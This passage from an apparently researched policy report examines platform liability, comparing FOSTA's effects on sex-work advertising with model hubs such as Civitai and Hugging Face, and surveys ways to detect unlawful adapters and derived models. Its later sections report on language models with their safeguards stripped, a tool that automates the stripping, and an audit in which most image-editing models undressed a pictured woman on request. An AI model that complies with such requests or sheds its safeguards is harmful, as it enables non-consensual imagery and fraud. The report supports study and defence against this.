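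Another argument for the law is that easy advertising makes the market larger. An earlier study by Jason Chan and colleagues, cited by Zeng and colleagues, found that Craigslist's arrival in a city raised prostitution cases by 17.6%. If so, making advertising harder might shrink the trade, and there were fewer advertisements for several months in 2018. Supporters can also argue that the authorities closed too few sites. Research on film and music piracy suggests that closing one or two sites only moves users to other sites, while disrupting many at once leads some users to stop.

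Zeng and colleagues draw a similar lesson and suggest that internet providers could block foreign sites. Goldman (2022), a law professor, replies in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* that blocking would just scatter the advertisements again and bring the usual problems of site blocking. Goldman also finds no evidence that FOSTA helped anyone, but this claim is too strong if it covers the prosecution of CityXGuide, a site that C-Fam reported was gaining users as others closed.

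### Surveys of sex workers

Several surveys report that the events of 2018 made sex workers poorer and less safe. For *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 online sex workers and 38 street-based workers. They conclude that the loss of Backpage and the new law harmed online workers' income, safety, health and contact with each other. Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and allies that opposes the law, ran the project. Whose Corner Is It Anyway, a group for street-based workers, advised on it and surveyed its own community.

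According to The Daily Dot, the "overwhelming majority" of street-based respondents reported no direct effect on their work or safety. They had not depended on websites, and the police had already been arresting them before the law. This is what one would expect if the loss of advertising caused the harm that online workers described. It also makes it less likely that respondents were blaming an unpopular law for everything.

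A later national survey by Melissa Ditmore and colleagues had 440 respondents. Among those whom platforms had removed, non-white, disabled and gender-nonconforming people were more likely to report losing income and safety. The researchers acknowledge they cannot confirm that their sample represents all American sex workers, according to Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer*.

None of these surveys drew a random sample, which would be close to impossible for illegal work. Surveys that spread through activist networks reach people who are organised and often angry about the law. They are unlikely to reach people under a trafficker's control, or people who left the trade when Backpage closed and were glad of it. The surveys are good evidence that the closures hurt many people, but they can't be used to estimate the number reliably. In December 2024 the Office of Senator Warren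 (2024) published a letter asking the government to study the question, since research so far "has been limited".

### Whether online advertising made women safer

Economists have also studied how safety changed when online advertising arrived. Craigslist opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times from 2002. In *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women*, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2017) used these differences in timing to compare cities before and after the opening, and estimated that the section reduced homicides of women by 17.4%. Opponents of FOSTA quoted the figure widely. A 2019 draft lowered it to 10%. The published version, *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (2024), estimates reductions of 12% to 18% in homicides of women and 7% to 9% in reported rapes. The suggested explanation is that women could work indoors,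 check clients beforehand and find suitable ones more easily.

*Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat, 2019) criticised the drafts. Its best objection is that the estimated effect is too large. The study counts killings of all women, because police records seldom show whether a victim sold sex. In the 2019 draft, a 10% fall meant about 175 fewer killings a year in the cities studied. But other researchers estimate that only 2.7% of female homicide victims are involved in the sex trade, which would be about 95 a year in the whole country, so Craigslist can't have prevented 175 killings of sex workers a year in those cities alone.

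The 2.7% rests on patchy records and could be much too low. But the true figure would have to be several times higher to resolve the discrepancy, because Craigslist presumably did not prevent every such killing. The published range of 12% to 18% makes the discrepancy worse.

Feifer and colleagues also argue that homicides were falling everywhere, partly because fewer men were killing their partners. This objection is less convincing, because comparing cities with and without the section removes most of the effect of a national decline. Cunningham and colleagues checked killings of men and killings by partners, and found no significant fall in either when the section opened. Although their method seems sound, their result seems too large. Online advertising may well have saved some lives, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

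Zeng and colleagues looked for the reverse effect after the 2018 closures, but found no significant change in female homicides, rapes, prostitution arrests or recorded trafficking cases in cities that had relied more on Backpage and Craigslist. They describe these null results as precisely estimated, but their standard errors suggest that female homicides could have risen or fallen by about a fifth, and recorded trafficking cases by roughly 30%, without being detected. The data also end nine months after the closures.

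The two studies are compatible. If working online protects women, and most advertisers were online again within months, there was little reason to expect homicides to rise. Goldman adds that the 2018 study leaves out male sex workers, most harms short of rape or murder, and the loss of lawful speech. The evidence does not show that the closures reduced trafficking, but it is too imprecise to rule out a reduction.

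### How courts narrowed the law

The Woodhull Freedom Foundation and four other plaintiffs challenged FOSTA in June 2018. In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law but read it narrowly. Judge Millett wrote for the court that "promote or facilitate" means to aid and abet, as it does in criminal law. Under this reading, an operator violates the law only if it intends to help with the prostitution of a particular person. The law does not cover general advocacy, safety advice to sex workers or historical archives of web pages.

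EFF, the digital rights group whose lawyers helped bring the case, welcomed the narrower reading but said the ruling left online intermediaries uncertain. Goldman (2023) wrote that a constitutional law can still be a bad one. The ruling came five years too late for Craigslist's users, because the company had no reason to wait for a narrower reading and had acted in two days on the broadest plausible one.

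Civil claims against hosts have also become harder to bring in the western states. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), victims argued that Reddit had profited from forums where users shared sexual images of children. The Ninth Circuit held that FOSTA's civil exception applies only if the site's own conduct violates the criminal ban on trafficking, which requires actual knowledge, and that failing to remove users' posts is not enough.

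A supplier can be more exposed to liability than a host. In 2016 a trafficker advertised a 13-year-old runaway, known in court papers as G.G., on Backpage. She and her mother sued Salesforce, which had sold customer-management software to Backpage. They alleged that Salesforce had given Backpage tailored advice and support for years while officials were publicly accusing the site of trafficking. In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), the federal appeals court in Chicago revived the suit by two votes to one. It held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Salesforce benefited from a venture it should have known was engaged in trafficking, and that they did not have to show it knew of G.G. herself. Section 230 did not protect Salesforce, because the claim did not treat it as a publisher.

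That ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it depends on a trafficking statute that lets victims sue those who "should have known". No general statute gives the subjects of fake nudes a similar claim against suppliers. If legislators wrote one, a cloud company that helped a nudification site grow could be liable, while a company that only rented it standard servers would have a better defence.

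### How far the comparison with models holds

The closest parallel for model hubs is Craigslist's decision to close a whole category of listings. The law did not define "facilitate", and Craigslist earned almost nothing from each listing and could not cheaply separate the unlawful ones from the rest. A hub would be in much the same position if a statute punished it for "facilitating" fake nudes. It earns little from a hobbyist's adapter, and an adapter that reproduces a face could serve a film-maker, a satirist or a stalker. The easy response would be to ban every adapter of a real person, or all sexual material, without examining any of it.

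The size of the penalty affects how much a platform removes. Craigslist's managers risked up to 25 years in prison. Fines under the Take It Down Act are much less frightening, so a hub might keep a category open and deal with complaints. Britain's proposed offence for image generators would carry a prison sentence, but its wording is narrower than a term like "facilitate", so it should cause less over-removal.

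Displacement would probably work differently for adapters than for advertisements. An advertisement is useful only while the person is available, and only in a city where buyers are looking at the same site. Justice Department officials told GAO that sites in this market need to connect local buyers and sellers, which is why most stay on the open web, where people can find them. An adapter is not tied to a place and does not expire. Each Backpage advertiser had to move separately, and after seven months they had replaced about three-quarters of what was lost. One person with saved copies could upload thousands of adapters to a new site in a day, and people who had already downloaded them would still have them.

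Removal can still help. An adapter works without a community of other users, so the people who use it have less reason to regroup on one prominent site. Some may move to places that a curious teenager would never find. Removal from a large hub could therefore reduce casual misuse while barely affecting determined users. The data on sex advertisements can't show whether this would happen, because almost everyone in that market had a strong reason to follow it when it moved.

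Inference providers resemble Backpage more closely than model hubs do. A nudification service has to keep its machines running, stay easy to find and collect payments. Backpage worked hard to keep its access to card payments, and the model hub Civitai has since lost its own. An inference provider can also hold evidence that investigators want, such as prompts, uploaded photographs and payment records, and a hub has less of this evidence. If liability pushed inference providers abroad, police could lose access to these records, as they did when Backpage closed.

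Over-removal by model hubs would also harm different people. Sex workers used the sites that closed to earn a living and to avoid dangerous clients, so the closures may have harmed some of the people Congress meant to protect. A woman whose face appears in an adapter does not depend on the hub for her safety. If the hub deletes too much, hobbyists, artists and researchers lose files and an audience.

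## How model platforms have behaved under pressure

Hugging Face had no content policy when its first major dispute over a model began in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, had trained the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the board more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser.

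Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment. According to Gorwa and Veale, he first offered to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment, which would have kept out people with little technical skill. Staff then decided to block access completely. Gorwa and Veale mention no legal threat. The pressure came from well-known researchers, and the site has good reason to care what researchers think because it relies on them for uploads.

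Hugging Face wrote its rules afterwards. Its May 2021 terms had let it remove anything at its sole discretion. In its August 2022 content policy, the company set standards for comments and discussions but only invited feedback on how to treat models and datasets. In June 2023 it replaced that policy with a single list of restrictions for everything on the site. Restricted content includes sexual content made without the consent of the person represented, malware, and anything that breaks applicable law. The company also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. The policy is broad enough to let the company remove almost any model it dislikes, but it doesn't require the company to look for violations.

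### Civitai before the ban

Civitai, a hub for image models founded in 2022, had about 3 million registered users by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Models of real people were a large part of what it offered. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four-fifths of these models were LoRA adapters. By December 2024, users were adding nearly 2,400 a month. Almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, though one user had uploaded 975.

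The Oxford researchers also hand-labelled a separate sample of models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" on Civitai were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures measure supply better than abuse. The researchers ran none of the models, for ethical reasons, and download counts don't show what pictures people made with them. A fan or a satirist could use an adapter depicting a film star without harming her. Still, uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", and 14 of the hundred most popular depicted adult-film performers.

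Civitai's rules forbade showing real people in a sexual or suggestive way, but they did not forbid uploading a model of someone who had not consented. An uploader could therefore advertise an adapter with sample pictures that followed the rules, and whoever downloaded it could use it to make sexual images. Civitai was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to produce realistic pictures of minors. So the company could enforce a rule about models, at least where the criminal law was clear and nobody would defend the uploader.

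Civitai also let users offer rewards in "Buzz", a site currency sold at 1,000 to the dollar, for models or pictures that other users would compete to make. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 of these "bounties" from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for depictions of real people, most often female celebrities. Some asked for explicit material despite the rules. The true number may be higher than 323, because a language model did the first sorting and could classify the most explicit requests only from their text.

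Civitai's bounties weaken the argument that it merely stored what users uploaded. A customer could commission an adapter of a particular woman through the site and pay in the site's own currency. A plaintiff trying to prove inducement, or suing over the platform's own conduct, would have much more evidence here than in a case about an unsolicited upload.

### Payment companies and the ban on real people

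The first outside pressure on Civitai came from the press. Its image generator ran on servers arranged by OctoML, an inference provider that, unlike a hub, could see the prompts and pictures. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML executives had said that some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies introduced new safeguards after 404 Media published its investigation.

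Payment companies then demanded more restrictions. Civitai banned several kinds of sexual and violent material, stopped creators from earning money on content depicting real people, and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. It still lost its card processor, and from May 23, 2025 nobody could use a card to buy Buzz or start a membership, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

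On May 22, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) describes the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and adds that it had to be complete that week. The notice then cites the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier, and the EU's AI Act.

The commercial reason explains Civitai's ban better than the legal one. The Take It Down Act gave platforms another year before their removal duties began, so it can't explain a deadline of a few days. It also probably doesn't cover adapters. The AI Act required labels on deepfakes but did not yet ban any tools for making them. Civitai's ban was also far wider than either law. It covered innocent pictures, including fan art of Indiana Jones if he looked like Harrison Ford.

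Civitai's rival Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025 and also blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Hugging Face was subject to the same new American law as Civitai and made no similar change. The two companies that restricted models of real people were the two that reported trouble with payments, but the three companies differ in many other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

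The law may have had an indirect influence through payment companies, although Civitai did not explain what its payment partners were worried about. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have written to payment processors about sexual deepfakes. Some of the commercial pressure on model hubs may therefore have come from payment companies' concern about their own legal risk.

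A payment processor has an even stronger incentive to over-remove than the web host in Hamdani's example. It collects a small fee from one medium-sized customer and gets none of the value of the models, so it loses little by demanding a ban on a whole category. The uploader of a lawful adapter cannot send a counter-notice to a card company. But this pressure works only on a business that needs its users' card payments, and most of what Hugging Face offers the public is free.

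Suppliers can also put pressure on platforms. At the end of July 2025, Stability AI changed its terms to prohibit using its models to make sexually explicit content. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator, as it explained in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Copies that people had already downloaded would still work despite the new terms.

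### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before removing them. Users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when the payment trouble became public, and the announcement made them hurry. By mid-July they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. 404 Media (2025) reported that others had moved their models to Tensor.Art, which then imposed its own restrictions.

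According to the same reporting, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. That figure came from Wagner and Cetinic. Their 2025 paper, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a dataset that contained 33,804 adapters of identifiable people, about 15% of the models collected. Later uploads could explain much of the gap between the figures. If uploads had continued at December's rate, the Oxford count of 34,439 would have reached about 46,000 by the time of the ban.

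At least a tenth of the deleted models therefore reappeared on one large hub within two months. The share that survived must be higher, since this figure excludes other sites and private collections. Moving the models took far fewer people than moving Backpage's advertisements had. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the archive.

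The ban probably deterred casual users, because the copies on Hugging Face had generic names and searching the site for an actress would not have turned them up. Those names also hide the copies from moderators who rely on titles and descriptions. The ban could not affect the 14.9 million earlier downloads, and none of these figures shows whether people made fewer fake nudes afterwards.

The copies may not all have broken Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover all the copies. When 404 Media looked at the policy in July 2025, it found a ban on non-consensual sexual content but no explicit ban on models of real people. The company may have changed the wording in between.

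Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still online, and Transformer's reporters found dozens of others whose file names openly described pornographic pictures of female celebrities. One produced sexual images resembling an actress as a teenager. After the reporters sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed only some of the models and left the main uploaders' accounts open. Its spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of.

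A host that waits for complaints behaves much like this, although a careful one would have dealt with the whole list. In copyright, the DMCA safe harbour requires a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and Hugging Face disabled the Archive of Our Own dataset soon after authors complained. But no American statute gave a woman depicted by an adapter a comparable way to put the company's legal protection at risk.

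### The AI Forensics audit

A year later, Bouchaud and Semenzin audited Hugging Face's browser-based Spaces using three methods, each of which offsets some of the others' weaknesses.

The researchers first examined the applications' source code. On June 25, 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. This part of the audit could not detect safeguards inside the models that the Spaces use, and the language model may have misread some of the code.

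To find out whether the models had safeguards of their own, the researchers tested nine that powered top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated photograph of a clothed woman and a single plain request to undress her. Seven complied. Nine models are too few to describe the whole site, though visitors would easily come across these. The researchers did not try to get around refusals, so the other two might have complied with a more persistent user.

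The last part of the study measured demand. The researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, without sexual branding, and recorded what people typed. The Spaces generated no pictures and showed every user an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a child.

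In total, about six in ten requests sought to undress or sexualise someone. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't tell how many users made these requests. Someone who received an error and tried again in different words may well have been counted twice. A second language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions by hand. They also acknowledge that they don't know how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

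Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because their Spaces did not advertise sexual content. That is plausible for Spaces that do advertise it, but less certain for ordinary ones, since a well-known, working tool might attract more people who just want to remove a background.

Only 3.6% of the requests concerned recognisable individuals, which matters for judging Civitai's ban, since it mainly removed adapters of celebrities and influencers. An image-editing model doesn't need an adapter trained on the victim, because the user supplies her photograph. A hub could therefore delete every adapter of a real person and still offer a tool that makes fake nude images of a classmate.

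### Hugging Face's reply and the official response

When WIRED asked about the audit, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Both statements appear in a July 30 letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

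The technical claim is reasonable, since users write the code for their own Spaces and a hub can't easily insert a filter into a million and a half programs. But the company could require a filter in popular image-editing Spaces, or refuse to lend its processors to those without one. On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin's project page.

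Hassan asked the company how it reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had identified as able to produce non-consensual intimate images and how many it had removed. She also asked what role Hugging Face, the Space's operator and the model's developer each play in preventing misuse, which is the question a court would face in a negligence case. She set a deadline of August 20, although a letter from one senator can't compel an answer.

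In France, Sarah El Haïry, the government's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. Loupia (2026) reported this on the same day in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. The EU's ban on nudification systems did not yet apply.

Defenders of open-source software reply that a repository is not a nudification service. In their view, which The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* summarises, Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and blaming it would mean blaming GitHub and every cloud company too. The argument is good for stored files but weaker for Spaces that run on Hugging Face's own processors, because the company supplies the computing power that produces the image and can switch it off. The Next Web also claims that Hugging Face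 enforces its policy on only 3% of the tools, which misreads the audit. The 3% refers to checks that the Spaces' creators had written and does not measure how many Spaces the company had removed.

### Model creators and private sharing

Platform rules seem to have limited influence on the people who make models. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 hobbyists and independent creators in the United States who had released image models. They generally supported rules against explicit harm but complained that they had no clear way to check whether a model was safe. Their sense of responsibility came mainly from the communities where they shared their work. Platforms promote tools such as attribution labels as a form of transparency, but the creators used them largely to protect themselves and build a reputation.

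Twelve of the 19 creators interviewed shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six of those shared them nowhere else. The proportion is probably unrepresentative, because the researchers recruited partly through Discord. People who make abusive adapters are also unlikely to volunteer for a recorded interview. But private sharing was evidently normal even among people with little to hide, such as creators of anime characters and teaching materials. If a hub became stricter, many creators would already have another place to share models, where victims and regulators could not easily look.

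Something similar may have happened to people who make sexual deepfakes. In May 2026 the forum 4chan abruptly closed a board where users had requested fake nudes, and the Take It Down Act's removal duties began. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that interest in making such images privately then rose on the site's technology board. More than 36,000 posts there mentioned AI image-making between May 20 and September 8. The number of these posts rose in late June and peaked in early August. Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, attributes part of the rise to users who wanted explicit images.

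The evidence for a shift is suggestive but not strong. Many of the posts were harmless, and a count of posts can't show how many people made anything. Users who had lost one board would naturally talk more on another, even if no law had changed. The August peak also came soon after the publicity about Hugging Face. If the shift is real, the law may have reduced the public circulation of these images, which causes much of the harm, while moving their production onto private computers.

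Ding and colleagues explain why pressure on one business so often has this result. They divide the technology behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories, from training datasets and models to search engines, app stores, developer platforms, essential service providers and payment processors. A campaign or statute usually targets only one category, and a replacement for the lost site or model soon appears. They recommend a shared database that would track all 11, so that researchers could see what each intervention changed. It would have helped people studying the Civitai ban, because researchers counted the models carefully beforehand, but journalists had to trace what happened afterwards by searching for copies.

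### Safety-stripped language models

Three recent publications give rough counts of the safety-stripped language models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from about 1,200 known examples and used the links between parent and derivative models to find more. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched by keyword and used a language model to sort the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a simpler count based on tags.

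| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | To August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including base models that never had any | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges | 12,182 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags such as "uncensored" | More than 6,500 |

The first two totals are similar but measure different things, and the third leaves out any model that its uploader didn't label. None of the three is exact, in part because 10a Labs, for instance, did not have people check the language model's decisions. By any of these counts, safety-stripped models make up well under 1% of what Hugging Face hosts. 10a Labs also cite research in which "uncensored" models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so the label does not guarantee that a model will answer all of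 them.

In November 2025, a new tool automated much of the work of making safety-stripped models. Uploaders published about 89 original models of this kind a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month afterwards.

Download counts are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million. But Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model that its developer released without safeguards, and people use it for many ordinary purposes. Gorwa and Veale also note that it is unclear whether Hugging Face's figures count new copies or repeated requests from the same programs. Download counts therefore can't be used to determine how many people use safety-stripped models, let alone how many misuse them.

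10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classified a quarter as openly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve lawful or unlawful ends. Venice.ai, an inference provider, commissioned a safety-stripped model from a well-known hobbyist developer and openly charges customers to use it.

Hugging Face is publicly known to have removed very few of these models. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that the company had taken down one that its uploader marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of others remained. An account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. Lin and colleagues found that the company acted only when users reported a model.

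Lin and colleagues regard uploading a model with its safeguards removed as a breach of Hugging Face's content policy. The 2023 version of the policy is less clear, because it restricts content that generates malicious code or promotes violence but does not prohibit a model merely for never refusing requests. Security researchers and novelists have lawful reasons to want such a model.

The more important reason Hugging Face has not acted against safety-stripped models is probably that no identifiable person has a claim. A photographer can send a copyright notice and a woman can report an adapter of her face, but someone defrauded with the help of a safety-stripped model will rarely know which model was used. Payment companies do not appear to have objected to these models either. Hugging Face has therefore been criticized over them but has faced hardly any of the pressures that led Civitai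 to act.

If the platform did act, copying would limit the effect. Other users had repackaged each original model an average of 2.4 times, and one developer's 192 models had led to about 1,800 copies. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models had also spread to five other hosting platforms. 10a Labs conclude that removing the originals would barely reduce availability. This is likely, but they infer it from the number of copies and did not measure what happened after a removal.

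Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, however, so a hub could curb much of the supply by acting against a few users. The number of applications built on these models also seems to depend more on convenience than on how many models exist. New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new models and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that lets developers install a model with one command. A model that remained available only somewhere obscure, in a format that takes effort to use, would probably be used in fewer applications.

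## Whether a platform can tell which models are unlawful

Hugging Face says it can't filter prompts or scan outputs across its whole site. But researchers have recently built tests that can often identify what an adapter depicts, which model it came from, or whether a web application will generate nude images of a stranger, without the uploader's help. None of these tests can show whether the people in the training photographs consented or whether an illustrator licensed their work, because the file doesn't contain that information. A platform can therefore automate the search for suspicious models, but someone still has to decide which are unlawful.

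### What uploaders disclose

A hub can easily read names, descriptions and sample pictures, but many uploaders provide very little. Roughly one in three Hugging Face models have no model card, and *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (2025) found that another 28.9% have an empty card or an unfilled template. Of the 1.92 million models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed their training datasets. Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models had a card, though the quality varied widely.

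An adapter file may also contain records left by the training software. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected these records for 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) About 21% had detailed records, including information about the training images and captions. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders control all of this information, so it mainly helps a hub catch people who aren't hiding anything. Checking it is still worthwhile, since some of the pornographic adapters that journalists found on Hugging Face had file names that openly described them.

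### Matching known files

Once a hub has removed a model, it can look for exact copies with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Identical files produce the same code even if their names differ. Uploaders used generic names in the archive of banned Civitai models on Hugging Face, but if Civitai had shared the hashes of the models it deleted, Hugging Face could have found every unaltered copy without running any of them.

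Exact hashing fails as soon as anyone alters the file, because changing a single number produces a completely different hash. Saving the weights at lower precision is enough to change the hash, even though the adapter still makes almost the same pictures. Hashes for photographs can still match after small changes because they are based on what the picture looks like. Weights have no appearance, so researchers have tried to find something equally stable in the numbers.

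### Reading the weights

An adapter changes a layer of the base model by adding the product BA to its weights. Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, calculate the direction in which BA pushes the layer's output most strongly. In the simplest case,

BA = γwaᵀ,

where a is the cue that activates the change, w is what the adapter adds to the output and γ is its strength. Multiplying the adapter's weights by four changes γ and the file's hash, but the direction w stays the same.

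The researchers trained a simple classifier on these directions, using adapters they had made from synthetic faces of children, young people and adults. It separated the age groups with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It gave no confident false alarms on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. The researchers used age as a lawful stand-in for child abuse material, so these figures don't show how well the method would detect adapters for actual abuse material.

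Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, tested their method on adapters, held by authorised organisations, that were specialised for child abuse images. Even trying to generate such an image is illegal in the United States and several other countries, so their method produces none. It loads the adapter into its base model, feeds in random noise and records the network's internal activity, without turning the result into an image. A classifier then compares that activity with that of known adapters.

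The method identified all 126 abusive adapters. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters for two older base models and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev. However, the samples for each base model were small. One had only 18 abusive adapters, and a test that misses one in ten would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that the results do not establish near-perfect detection in practice. They also studied only adapters trained directly on abusive material, not harmful abilities that arise from combining several models.

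A hub may also want to find out what an adapter depicts when it has no particular subject to check for. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for the words to which an adapter's weights respond most strongly. The method then generates pictures from the best candidates, with and without the adapter, and chooses the prompt whose pictures with the adapter are consistent with each other and differ most from the base model's. For one adapter, the search recovered "brad" and "pitt" from the weights alone.

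Qiu and colleagues tested their method by checking each adapter against its true subject and one wrong subject. Of the matches the method reported, 98% were correct (its precision), and it found 98% of the true matches (its recall). They tested it on adapters for two families of base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Adapters for these families make up only about 23% of those in the survey by Africa and colleagues, while adapters for FLUX make up 69%.

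How much a hub learns from such a result depends on the law. No consent could make an adapter for child abuse images acceptable, so a hub that can reliably detect one can nearly determine whether it is unlawful. An adapter for images of Brad Pitt may be lawful or unlawful, and its weights would look much the same either way.

### Tracing a model to its parent

If someone modifies a language model that a hub has removed and uploads it again, a provenance test may reveal the connection. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent and counts how often both produce the same next word or word fragment. The test then compares the suspect with several unrelated models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than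 with any of the unrelated models, the test treats it as derived from that parent.

Across more than 600 Hugging Face models, this test found 80–90% of the real relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. Nikolić and colleagues warn that it may miss heavily modified models.

The 2025 test also did much worse in a later comparison. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) set several tests to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. The 2025 test then caught 19.4% of related pairs, while their own test, Stemma, caught 87.8%. Stemma uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong and that an unrelated model answers differently. It relies on wrong answers because two unrelated models will often agree on a right answer but are much less likely to make the same 40 mistakes.

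Part of the gap arose because Zhang and colleagues gave many of the parent models plain text but gave the suspect models the same questions in a chat format, which made the older tests work less well. When all the models received plain text, the best older test caught 81.6% and Stemma caught 89.8%. None of these results covers an uploader who knows the test and adapts the model to defeat it.

Even with a 1% error rate, a hub that compared 2.9 million models with one banned parent would wrongly flag about 29,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues say Stemma should not be the only basis for enforcement. Descent from a banned model is also weak evidence of illegality, because someone may have fine-tuned the model to remove whatever was wrong with it.

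### Prompting hosted applications

A platform can test an application it hosts by using it. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a tool that AI Forensics built after its audit found that seven of nine leading image-editing models would undress a woman on request. The tool compares the faces in the original and edited photographs, and separately checks the edited one for nudity. An application fails only if the edited picture is sexual and still shows the same person, because a nude picture of someone who doesn't exist is not an intimate image of anyone.

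Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge some gaps in their method. Their cut-off for deciding that two faces match is arbitrary. A nudity detector can miss pictures that sexualise someone who is still dressed, and users of the audit's test applications requested such pictures too. The tool also can't compare faces when a user types a celebrity's name and supplies no photograph, although it could be combined with software that recognises celebrities. The last gap matters little for image editors, since few of the abusive requests in the audit concerned public figures, but it matters much more for the celebrity adapters that Civitai banned, because they work from text.

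Some people have objected that a hub can't test Spaces automatically because each one runs its creator's own code. Bouchaud and Faddoul reply that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a framework for building AI demos. Other programs can operate almost any Gradio application automatically. The objection is therefore weak for popular Spaces, but less popular ones may use Gradio less often, and the hub would have to repeat the test whenever a creator changed the code.

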